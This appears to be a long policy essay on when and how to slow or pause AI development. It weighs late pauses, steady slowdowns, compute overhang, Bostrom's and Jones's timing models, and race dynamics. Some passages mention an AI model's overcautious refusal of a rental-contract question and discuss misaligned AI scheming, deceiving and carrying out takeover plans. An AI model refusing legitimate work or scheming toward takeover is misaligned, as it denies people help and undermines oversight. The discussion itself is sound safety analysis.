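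Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, suggested that Sparrow failed because it was a weak model, and that more capable models will extend good behaviour to new situations more reliably. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a recent model, had mistaken his question about a rental contract for a cyberattack and refused to answer. He agrees that models may be getting better at this but thinks nobody should rely on it. The overcautious refusal is weak evidence for either view. It shows that current models still misjudge new situations, but little can be inferred from it about what goals a superintelligence would have.

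Irving says Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already arguing around 2018 that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. But Transformer quotes Amodei as writing that problems are particularly likely once AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then take far more actions, including deception.

Reed recalls another reply from Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who argued that models will not learn to attempt to take over the world because developers mostly train them on tasks that would take a week or a month, too short for a takeover to be a useful strategy. Irving calls this completely wrong, because a plan that takes years can consist of many tasks that each take less than a week, and a model that can write the plan and correct its own mistakes may be able to carry it out.

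The trend so far supports a more optimistic view. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, although not by enough to keep up with the rising stakes. This trend has lasted through several generations of models, which is some reason to expect it to continue in the next. But people, or AIs that people can check, made those measurements. If Irving is right about what changes above human level, the measurements will become less reliable at the same point as the training does.

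He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, though he accepts that it could take ten or twenty. On the shorter timetable, a field with four years of serial work left would run out of time even with unlimited labour. For the serial part, he proposes using more mathematics. Researchers would write down a simplified model of a superintelligent system and try to prove whether a given alignment method works on it. Computers can check proofs, so AI labour may speed up this theory more than it speeds up work with no clear test of success.

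If that works, AI would shorten some of the conceptual research that Soares expects to be slowest. People would still have to judge whether a simplified model is like the real one in the ways that matter, because a valid proof about the first applies to the second only if it is. Irving says that researchers cannot yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any of the methods companies use to supervise stronger models would keep working at scale.

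## Slowing all the time or pausing at a chosen point

Extra time for alignment research is more useful at some stages of AI development than at others. A company with a six-month lead, or a government that can hold its companies back for a year, has to decide when to use that time, and could follow one of four basic patterns.

| Pattern | What happens to AI progress |
|---|---|
| Steady slowdown | It continues throughout at a reduced speed |
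| Series of stops | It halts at each new level until researchers understand the current models, then resumes |
| Single pause | It runs at full speed up to a chosen level of capability, then halts for a time |
| Matching a rival | The leader goes only as fast as its nearest rival |

A company with a short lead can slow down only very slightly if it does so all the time. Suppose it could build superintelligence in 36 months at full speed and its rival would need 42. It could stop completely for six months and still finish at the same time as the rival, or it could spread that delay over the whole period by working at 86% of full speed. If it worked at half speed from the start, the rival would catch up in a year. A large steady slowdown therefore requires rivals to slow down too.

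### The case for a late pause

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, the draft plan from the first section for a company with a lead of one to twelve months, recommends a single late pause. The company keeps scaling while AI starts to speed up its research. It pauses once its models, aligned or not, are generally capable enough for handoff, meaning they could in principle take over both capability and alignment research from people. It uses most of its lead during this pause to make the models trustworthy and better at alignment work. It saves some for after handoff, because the AIs in charge will need time to align their successors.

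The planners give two reasons for waiting. More capable AI can do more safety research in each month of the pause, and researchers can study models closer to the ones they fear. The argument holds only if the danger before the threshold is fairly low compared with the danger after it, because otherwise the company might not reach the pause safely.

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gave similar advice in 2025. He recommended scaling quickly until AI greatly speeds up research.

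The planners would stop earlier in some circumstances. Models might become too dangerous to use before they reach the threshold, though the planners would accept some of that risk to have more time at the threshold. A company with a large lead would have time to pause both before the threshold and at it. Weak security is another reason to slow down early, because a rival that depends on stolen models can't go much faster than the company it steals from.

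They would continue past the threshold if smarter AI could greatly speed up the remaining research, or if the company had a method it trusted to prevent scheming at higher capability levels. A company might also need stronger AI for a plan that doesn't end in handoff, such as using AI to enhance human intelligence. A safety team that cannot stop its employer from scaling may have to finish its most basic work at whatever capability level the company has reached.

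Even with the pause, the planners think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to miss the stopping point. A company would probably scale past it while insisting that people were still in charge, until its staff could no longer keep up with what the AIs were doing and handoff happened without anyone deciding on it.

### How much a company gains by waiting

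To see what the case for waiting depends on, suppose a company has six months of lead to use, and AI help raises the speed of its safety research evenly from 1 to 5 times the human rate as its models improve. The company can use the lead before AI helps at all, in equal parts along the way, or at the end. The numbers are made up, and the example includes only the research done during the delay.

| When the company spends its lead | Research-months if AI help reaches 5 times | Research-months if human checking caps the gain at 2 times |
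|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 6 |
| Evenly | 18 | about 11 |
| Late | 30 | 12 |

If nothing limits the AI's help, the late pause produces five times as much research as the early one. But Bowkis and colleagues expect people to have trouble checking research that AIs produce. If checking limits the gain to two times, the late pause produces less than one research-month more than spreading the lead evenly, though still twice as much as the early pause.

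With the cap, the company gains nothing by delaying the pause after AI has doubled its research speed. Pausing at that point would also yield 12 research-months, with a weaker and probably less dangerous model. The planners would usually not scale past their threshold for a similar reason. They expect that people would have to hold smarter AIs back until people understood the AIs' work. If human understanding becomes the limit sooner, the same reasoning supports an earlier pause.

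A late pause may also never happen. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, warns that a government waiting to act might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the threshold until it had passed more dangerous ones. Suppose a company that spends its lead evenly always gets the full benefit, while a company that waits might get nothing. Waiting then produces more research on average only if the chance of missing the pause is below 40% without the cap, or below about 6% with it.

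### The danger of waiting

The illustration leaves out the risk of keeping a powerful model running while the research continues. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes it. The paper uses the scenario behind Gan's budget model, in which 18 months at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that danger falls in the last three months.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance is a hazard of 1.386. If the company pauses briefly and then carries on as before, each month of the pause reduces the hazard by about

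(monthly gain in protection × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still for a month

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Over time, new knowledge has less danger left to reduce, and the model already in use becomes more dangerous. From about month 16, an extra month does more harm than good.

Gan then looks for the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute to safety research. The best time depends on how much more productive that research becomes as AI improves, and on how much early knowledge still applies to later models.

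| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, starting at once gets most of the benefit. These results come from assumed numbers, but they show why a large increase in research speed doesn't by itself show that waiting is better. The company gets that increase only by building models that are more dangerous to keep running.

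The conflict with the roadmap is smaller than it looks. Gan's month 0 is when AI can already do all of a company's programming, so even an immediate pause in the scenario comes later than a pause today. Gan also stops counting danger once AI outperforms top experts, assuming that such an AI could help align its successors. The planners worry most about those successors. If the danger continues past that point, knowledge gained late can reduce much more of it, and Gan finds that late delays can then be worthwhile.

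### Slowing down throughout

One proposal from 2026 would slow AI so that a year of progress at the 2025 pace took five to ten years. If superintelligence is three years away at that pace, it would arrive in 15 to 30 years instead.

The slowdown could begin as soon as governments were able to enforce it and continue until superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose when to start or end a pause. Alignment researchers would keep getting slightly stronger models to study, which matters if they can't solve alignment using today's models. Workers would also have more time to retrain, and governments more time to pass laws.

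One critic replied that a slowdown has the same problems as a pause. Someone still has to choose the right speed, and deciding that it is safe to keep scaling is as hard as deciding that it is safe to resume. The critic argued that if researchers turn out to need stronger models, governments can lift the pause and let progress continue slowly. The critic also thought a pause was simpler for governments to enforce, but later added that few people have worked out how a slowdown would operate and that a slowdown might prove easier.

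A pause seems easier to write into law, because "no training runs above this size" is a clearer rule than "progress at one fifth of the 2025 rate". But a commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* expects that even a strictly enforced limit on training compute would only slow AI progress by a factor of two to four, because developers would find more efficient methods and spread their training across many sites. If so, a three-year pause would allow 9 to 18 months of ordinary progress. Companies may also object less to a slowdown. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that the leading developers agree to slow their releases step by step, since an immediate halt is hard for them to accept.

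A second reply to the 2026 proposal makes the stronger objection that a steady rate does not depend on whether people understand what they have built. It argues that progress should instead stop until experts broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing models and, ideally, that society knows how to respond to them. Progress could then move to the next level and stop again.

Suppose researchers need one month to understand the next model and eleven months to understand the one after it. A steady slowdown that allows six months for each wastes five months on the first and leaves them five months short on the second. Pausing at each model for as long as researchers need to understand it would take the same twelve months in total.

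Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, prefers something close to this. He compares it to policies that require some companies to meet safety standards before moving to a more capable model. The restraint applies at every new level of capability, unlike a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would also let regulators adjust the standards, for instance if projects outside the system are catching up.

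A stop requires someone to judge when understanding of the models has caught up with their capabilities. If the tests are misleading, or a company under pressure interprets them generously, the stop ends too soon. A fixed slowdown doesn't depend on that judgement, so it still provides extra time when people are wrongly confident in their models.

However, it may gain that time at the wrong stage. One proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The project says that limiting capability research to a constant share gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project cares more about slowing down later, when going too quickly is riskier and smarter AI can help with safety. Letting companies use only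 models at least nine months old for AI research would slow progress less at first and more later.

Gan tests the case where researchers learn nothing from the extra safety research. In that case, a constant limit on capability research that extends the scenario from 18 to 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A rule that makes companies use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds more time at the most dangerous levels. In this model, slowing down late is better only if researchers learn enough from the extra time.

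The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would allow no more than, say, 1% a month. A company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety and would have to slow down or stop when it didn't. The project admits that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press the assessors for lower ones.

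### Matching the nearest rival

When a rival gets much of its progress from the leader, slowing the leader also slows the rival. The rival may train its models on the leader's outputs, copy its published methods or steal its models. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. It therefore needs 12 months, instead of six, to catch up with a leader that stops.

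AI 2040 considers a more extreme case in which American companies coordinate, but their security is so poor that most Chinese progress comes from leaks. Slowing down early would then have almost no downside for the companies. AI 2040 suggests that they should plausibly go only as fast as China would by default. They might never stop completely, or they might keep to that speed until the handoff threshold and then pause.

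Companies could also use the time to improve their security before they build more dangerous models that others might steal. The AI Futures Project thinks this could give the United States a larger lead at superhuman levels of AI than racing would.

The difficulty is knowing how fast the rival could go without help. In Gan's model, a leader that goes more slowly than the rival's own research eventually loses its lead, unless it finishes first. Even if the leader slowed down and stayed ahead, the rival would later need less time to catch up, so the leader could not pause for as long at the threshold.

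### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that progress could jump when the pause ends. While companies can't train stronger models, chips still improve, data centres grow and researchers have new ideas. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls the result an overhang, meaning that the leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable once allowed to, especially by training with more compute.

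AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that faster progress after a pause would be dangerous because safety researchers would have less time with each generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to them. If people knew in advance that progress would speed up, it might be better not to pause and to let limited computing power keep progress smooth, but nobody knows whether it would speed up.

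The size of the overhang depends partly on chips. In a comment on *Against argument from overhang risk*, one reader estimates that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. Others reply that chip makers invest according to the demand they expect, so a long pause would lead them to build less. A narrow ban on training the largest models would have a smaller effect on chip production, because companies would still need chips to serve customers.

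The objection also depends on whether progress after a pause catches up with where it would have been or resumes at its old rate. In a rough calculation using the formulas in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, which doubles the speed of research. If the company pauses at the start and then returns to its usual share of capability research, it completes the 18 months of progress in about 11 months after the pause. The pause therefore delays the final result by only about five months.

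Limits on hardware could preserve the other seven. If compute didn't grow during the pause, the progress afterwards would take the full 18 months. Limiting how companies use their compute would also work. After a one-year pause, a company in Gan's model can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half. A regulator who enforced that lower share could prevent the jump while still letting companies build data centres, but the rule would have to stay in force after the pause ended.

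People could still develop new ideas under either limit. The AI Futures Project expects companies under a pause to prepare training data and find more efficient ways to run their models. A later training run could achieve more with the same chips, so hardware limits would shrink the overhang but not eliminate it.

The objection's importance depends on whether it shows that an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful, two claims that *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out people often fail to separate. If a 12-month pause delays a company's progress by only five months, the pause is less helpful, but the company still has 12 months to study its existing models.

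In Gan's scenario, the jump can reduce risk. If researchers learn nothing about safety, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points, because the company afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that training a stronger model quickly is no riskier than training it slowly. If it is riskier, as people who worry about overhang generally believe, the jump could make the pause harmful. A pause in which researchers learn nothing also raises the risk if it starts after about month 13, because the model already in use is too dangerous by then.

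The If Anyone Builds It piece *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* rejects the whole argument, because building AI as early as possible does nothing to solve alignment. It adds that Sam Altman cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to move fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's later behaviour is good reason to doubt that the argument influenced him much, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

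Overhang is a bigger problem in a long international pause. The AI Futures Project describes the unused compute as "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its AI 2040 scenario therefore includes a threat to destroy each other's compute. In Gan's model, growing compute also makes cheating easier, and after two years of a pause, a rival could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Pausing at a higher capability level may add to this problem. *AI breakout time* argues that stronger AI speeds up research on its successor, so someone who breaks a late pause needs less time to reach dangerous capabilities.

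A steady slowdown would have the same problem if it limited research while data centres kept growing. Companies would build up unused compute the whole time, and the jump could come whenever governments stopped enforcing the limit.

### When slowing has to start early

A late pause is not enough if alignment needs more calendar time than the pause can provide. In the earlier example, four years of the research are serial. If AI would reach the handoff threshold in two years at full speed, and the longest possible pause there is one year, researchers would have only three years. Developers would also have to spread the two years of progress over three, by working at two thirds of full speed, or make earlier stops that add up to a year.

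AI that was good at conceptual research could remove the shortage by making the year at the threshold much more productive. But nobody can be sure of that in advance, and by the time developers find out, the chance to slow down earlier will have passed. A government that takes the need for long serial research seriously therefore has to start slowing AI before it knows whether that is necessary.

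Developers also need to go slowly when they might not notice a dangerous threshold until they have passed it. If a company takes two months to recognise that it should have stopped, it will have made two months of further progress at full speed, but only the equivalent of about 12 days if it was working at one fifth of that speed. This is a reason to slow down when approaching dangerous capabilities, though it doesn't require slowing down years before.

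Developers do not need to slow down continuously if they can recognise the dangerous stage in time, stop there, and stay stopped for as long as the research takes. Slowing earlier would then only use up time that would be more useful later. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that analysts set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Once a company crossed one, incentives would move its resources towards other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

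A threshold rule still needs some preparation. The AI Futures Project wants companies to try out a requirement to spend roughly 5–20% of their compute on safety research now, so that regulators learn how to enforce it before they have to do so in a hurry. Its members all favour aggressive slowing from about when AI can automate software engineering, which their median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Some think that starting aggressive slowing today would clearly do good on average, while others think it would make little or no difference.

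## What delay would cost society

A slowdown or pause would make everyone, not just the AI industry, wait longer for the benefits of more capable AI. The largest loss could be medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early work on AI risk, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. He expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and to reverse ageing. If he is right, many of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived for a very long time.

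### What would arrive late

Delaying AI would also delay other scientific progress. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* describes Dario Amodei's vision of AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. At that rate, each year of delay would postpone about ten years' worth of ordinary progress.

Delay would also postpone economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers AI that raises growth from 2% a year to 10%, a high figure he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. A one-year delay would then leave output about 7% lower than without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasted. A ten-year delay would leave it 53% lower. The United States would lose about $2.3 trillion in the first year.

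Society would keep the AI it already has during a pause, since most proposals restrict only the training of stronger models or the research behind them. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models, and people would go on finding new uses for them. Rules that take computing power from customers are an exception. In Gan's budget model, customers lost 11.5% of their services to safety research.

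The next few models may also prevent fewer deaths than people expect. Bostrom doubts that AI slightly short of general human ability would quickly reduce death rates, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that less general and less autonomous AI could bring very large benefits. If so, a pause on only the most general and autonomous systems would give up much less than a pause on all AI.

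### A break-even condition for people now alive

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes superintelligence. The simplest calculation counts only the people now alive whom superintelligence would save. Each year 62 million people die, about 0.75% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence could arrive today, with an 80% chance of saving everyone alive when it arrived and a 20% chance of killing everyone.

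If superintelligence launched immediately with a 20% risk of going badly, it would save 800 of every 1,000 people on average. If the launch came a year later, 7.5 of the 1,000 would have died, and saving 800 of the remaining 992.5 on average would require an 80.6% chance of going well, or a risk of 19.4%. The delay would therefore save more people on average if it cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If 75 people died over a ten-year delay, 925 would remain, and the risk would have to fall below 13.5%, a cut of about 6.5 points.

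In general, if p is the risk of launching now and d is the share of people who die during the delay, waiting pays when

cut in risk > (1 − p) × d ÷ (1 − d)

| Risk of launching now | Cut needed for a one-year delay | Cut needed for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | impossible |
| 20% | 0.6 points | 6.5 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |

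A delay does less harm when the starting risk is higher, because an early launch would save fewer people. At a starting risk of 5%, a ten-year delay would do more harm than good even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe, since 7.5% of people would die in the meantime.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and dropping them moves the answer in different directions.

| Assumption | What might be true instead | Cut in risk needed |
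|---|---|---|
| 0.75% of people die each year | Ordinary medicine improves | Smaller |
| 0.75% of people die each year | A war or pandemic kills more | Larger |
| Superintelligence saves everyone alive | Only some people get the treatments, but everyone faces the risk | Smaller |
| Failure kills everyone | Some people survive it | Larger |
| Nothing is worse than death | Failure leaves people in permanent servitude | Smaller |
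| Extra centuries of life far outweigh ordinary years | People care more about the near future | Smaller |
| Waiting creates no new dangers | A less careful developer takes the lead | Larger |
| Only people now alive count | Future generations count too | Usually much smaller |

Some of these changes matter a lot. If failure killed half the people alive and superintelligence saved the rest, a one-year delay would have to cut the 20% risk by 1.4 percentage points, instead of 0.6, to be worthwhile.

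The death rate is well known, but nobody knows how much risk a year of research would remove. Gan's scenario assumes that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, though a cut of 0.2 percentage points would have been enough to justify the pause. If alignment researchers were stuck, a year's delay might remove no risk and only harm people now alive.

### Bostrom's timing model

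Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, but the patient may die first.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then makes people's lives longer on average if

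(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result gives very little guidance on when to launch, because it compares launching only with never having superintelligence.

He next models the risk as falling by a fixed percentage each year and calculates the delay that would give people the longest lives on average.

| How fast the risk falls | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
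|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow but steady progress on safety tends to justify the longest delays. If the risk falls very quickly, a short delay removes most of it, and if it hardly falls, people die during the delay for little gain in safety.

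Many of these delays are much shorter than the break-even calculation suggests, mainly because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. He gets this figure by dividing 1 by the 40 years people have left, but it is over three times the actual death rate of 0.75%. At 2.5%, about 22% of people would die in ten years, so a ten-year delay would not be worth it even if it completely removed a 20% risk. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, using the actual rate in his formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The right figure is probably somewhat lower than 11 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

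His later models add other preferences. Suppose people discount the future by 3% a year, so that a year of life counts for less the further away it is. The best delay in the same example rises from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of life that superintelligence could make possible are worth less. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If each extra year also adds less value than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years.

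Bostrom favours a version of the late pause, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once researchers can study the real system, they cut the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the following year and 5% for five years after that. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The assumed period of fast progress ends at that point, so the pause is short largely because of that assumption. If fast progress lasted longer, the best pause could be longer too.

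The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he argues that an early launch would usually suit them better than it would suit people who are young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably favour launching sooner, though he does not say that policy should give them that weight.

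Haggstrom objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a developer should get a solid majority of the world's population to agree before taking such a risk, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He also notes that in some of the paper's cases, the recommendation is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. In those cases waiting would improve safety little or not at all, but they show how much risk is acceptable under the model in exchange for longer lives.

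In the comments on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argues that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that concern for children is a reason to wait, while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. He agrees that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis. He also says he does not endorse the view that only existing people matter morally, and the paper says its analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

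Other commenters say the paper gives too little weight to ways of saving lives without superintelligence, including better anti-ageing medicine and cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but points out that hardly anyone has chosen cryonics.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit.

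Americans may already be close to the highest level of well-being that wealth can provide. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If γ is 2, the average American is at 6 on a scale of well-being that ends at 7. Unlimited wealth could then raise their well-being by only a sixth, while extinction would take away all of it.

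In his first model, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings the total risk to 33%. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, society should not use the AI at all with either value of γ.

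A second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start and also lets AI reduce deaths. The table gives the largest extinction risk that society should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

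With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in this model from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. If superintelligence made people rich without helping them live longer, a long delay would be easy to justify.

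Jones compares using the AI with never using it, so his limits on acceptable risk do not show when to start. A society that would accept a 29% risk rather than go without the AI should still wait a year if that would bring the risk down to 20%. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk can't go any lower and then apply his calculation. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses that make AI safer. According to a correction from August 2025, pausing is better than not pausing in some cases, a result that an error in the original code had hidden.

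### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all future human lives. If humanity could otherwise last another ten million years, a ten-year delay would use up one millionth of that time. With a starting extinction risk of 20%, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 0.00008 percentage points, about 1/80,000 of the 6.5 points needed when only people now alive count.

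Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Haggstrom quotes a stronger claim from Bostrom's 2013 work, that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

The real threshold is higher, because something else might destroy humanity during the delay. The earlier formula still works if d is the chance of such a disaster. If that chance is 0.1% over ten years, and superintelligence would have prevented the disaster, the delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.08 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

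Some people reject the argument because they think ethics should be about people who exist. On their view, a delay harms the people who die during it, while nobody is harmed by never having been born. Others doubt that the public cares much about the distant future. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites falling birth rates, the continued use of fossil fuels and a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it plainly.

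Another commenter replies that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. These examples suggest that people give the future some weight, though probably much less than they give themselves.

Giving even modest weight to future generations makes a much longer delay acceptable. One commenter repeated Bostrom's calculation for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they could wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and their life expectancy would fall only from 1,120 years to 1,008. Eleven years is the longest they would be willing to wait, and they may not need to wait that long.

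Jones finds a case in which caring more about the future justifies more risk. If AI halves the death rate and society gives distant generations nearly as much weight as the present one, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because each future generation would also live longer. Again, he is comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could build the same AI a few years later, people in the distant future would lose little from the delay.

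The argument from future generations is also hard to apply, because no one can measure a change of 0.00008 points in the risk of extinction, or even tell whether a particular delay would lower the risk or raise it. If a badly designed pause raised the risk by that much, the same argument would count heavily against it. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore care much more about whether a delay makes extinction less likely than about how long it lasts.

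### Dangers that waiting creates

A delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might have removed, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Existing AI could make some of these dangers worse. If these dangers raised the yearly death rate from 0.75% to 0.85%, a one-year delay would have to cut a 20% risk by about 0.7 points instead of 0.6 to be worthwhile. In Bostrom's example with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20%, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from about nine months to less than four.

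A delay could do far more damage if it let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a careful company could reduce its risk from 20% to 15% by waiting a year, but the wait created a one in five chance that a reckless rival would get there first with a superintelligence that carried a 50% risk. The average risk after the delay would be 22%, compared with 20% for launching immediately. Waiting lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of getting ahead is below one in seven.

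Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. People might keep finding reasons to put off the launch, or a political campaign for a pause might discredit superintelligence so badly that no government would ever allow it. If a one-year pause had a 5% chance of lasting forever, the break-even cut for people now alive would rise from 0.6 points to 4.8. Like the rest of the break-even calculation, this figure counts every death after an ordinary lifetime as a loss. People who think an ordinary life is good enough would be much less troubled by a permanent ban.

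A pause would also give power to whoever decides who may build AI. If a government banned private development but exempted national security, the most capable systems would move into military programmes, with less public oversight and possibly less competent alignment work. Bostrom thinks this could make a coup easier, and that enforcing a worldwide ban might require controls that lead towards a totalitarian state. Building AI quickly has a similar danger, because the first company or government to control a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else. A delay reduces that danger only if people use the time to limit what the eventual builders can do with a superintelligence.

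## Whether one company can pay alone

A company that delays a model for safety bears most of the cost itself, while everyone benefits if the delay prevents a catastrophe. Its rivals can keep developing theirs in the meantime. A company may therefore skip safety work its leaders would like to do, and its rivals may skip it for the same reason. Whether a company can do this work anyway depends largely on how far ahead it is and how much it would lose by falling behind.

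### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

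Suppose there are five teams with an enmity of 1. Their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 3, and no team knows any of them, even its own. If all five choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning and there is no disaster. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 23%, and its chance of winning safely to 21%. The other teams have the same reason to cut. They stop gaining from further cuts when

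s = μ ÷ (e × n)

where μ is the highest possible capability and n is the number of teams. Here s is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Each team still has a 20% chance of winning, but only a 12% chance of winning safely, and the chance of disaster is 40%. All five would have done better by keeping to complete safety.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when teams know more about one another:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
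|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

More competitors mean more danger in every row. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than taking risks and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that has no need to cut corners.

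When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and trying to win. With less enmity, the same lead allows more safety. Halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster in the bottom right of the table from 54% to 33%.

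### What later models change

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only improves a competitor's chances. Competitors who learn that they are far apart take more care, while those who learn that they are close cut safety. The first effect is larger unless a small lead almost guarantees a win, so knowing rivals' strength usually makes the race less dangerous than if each side knew only its own. The paper cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

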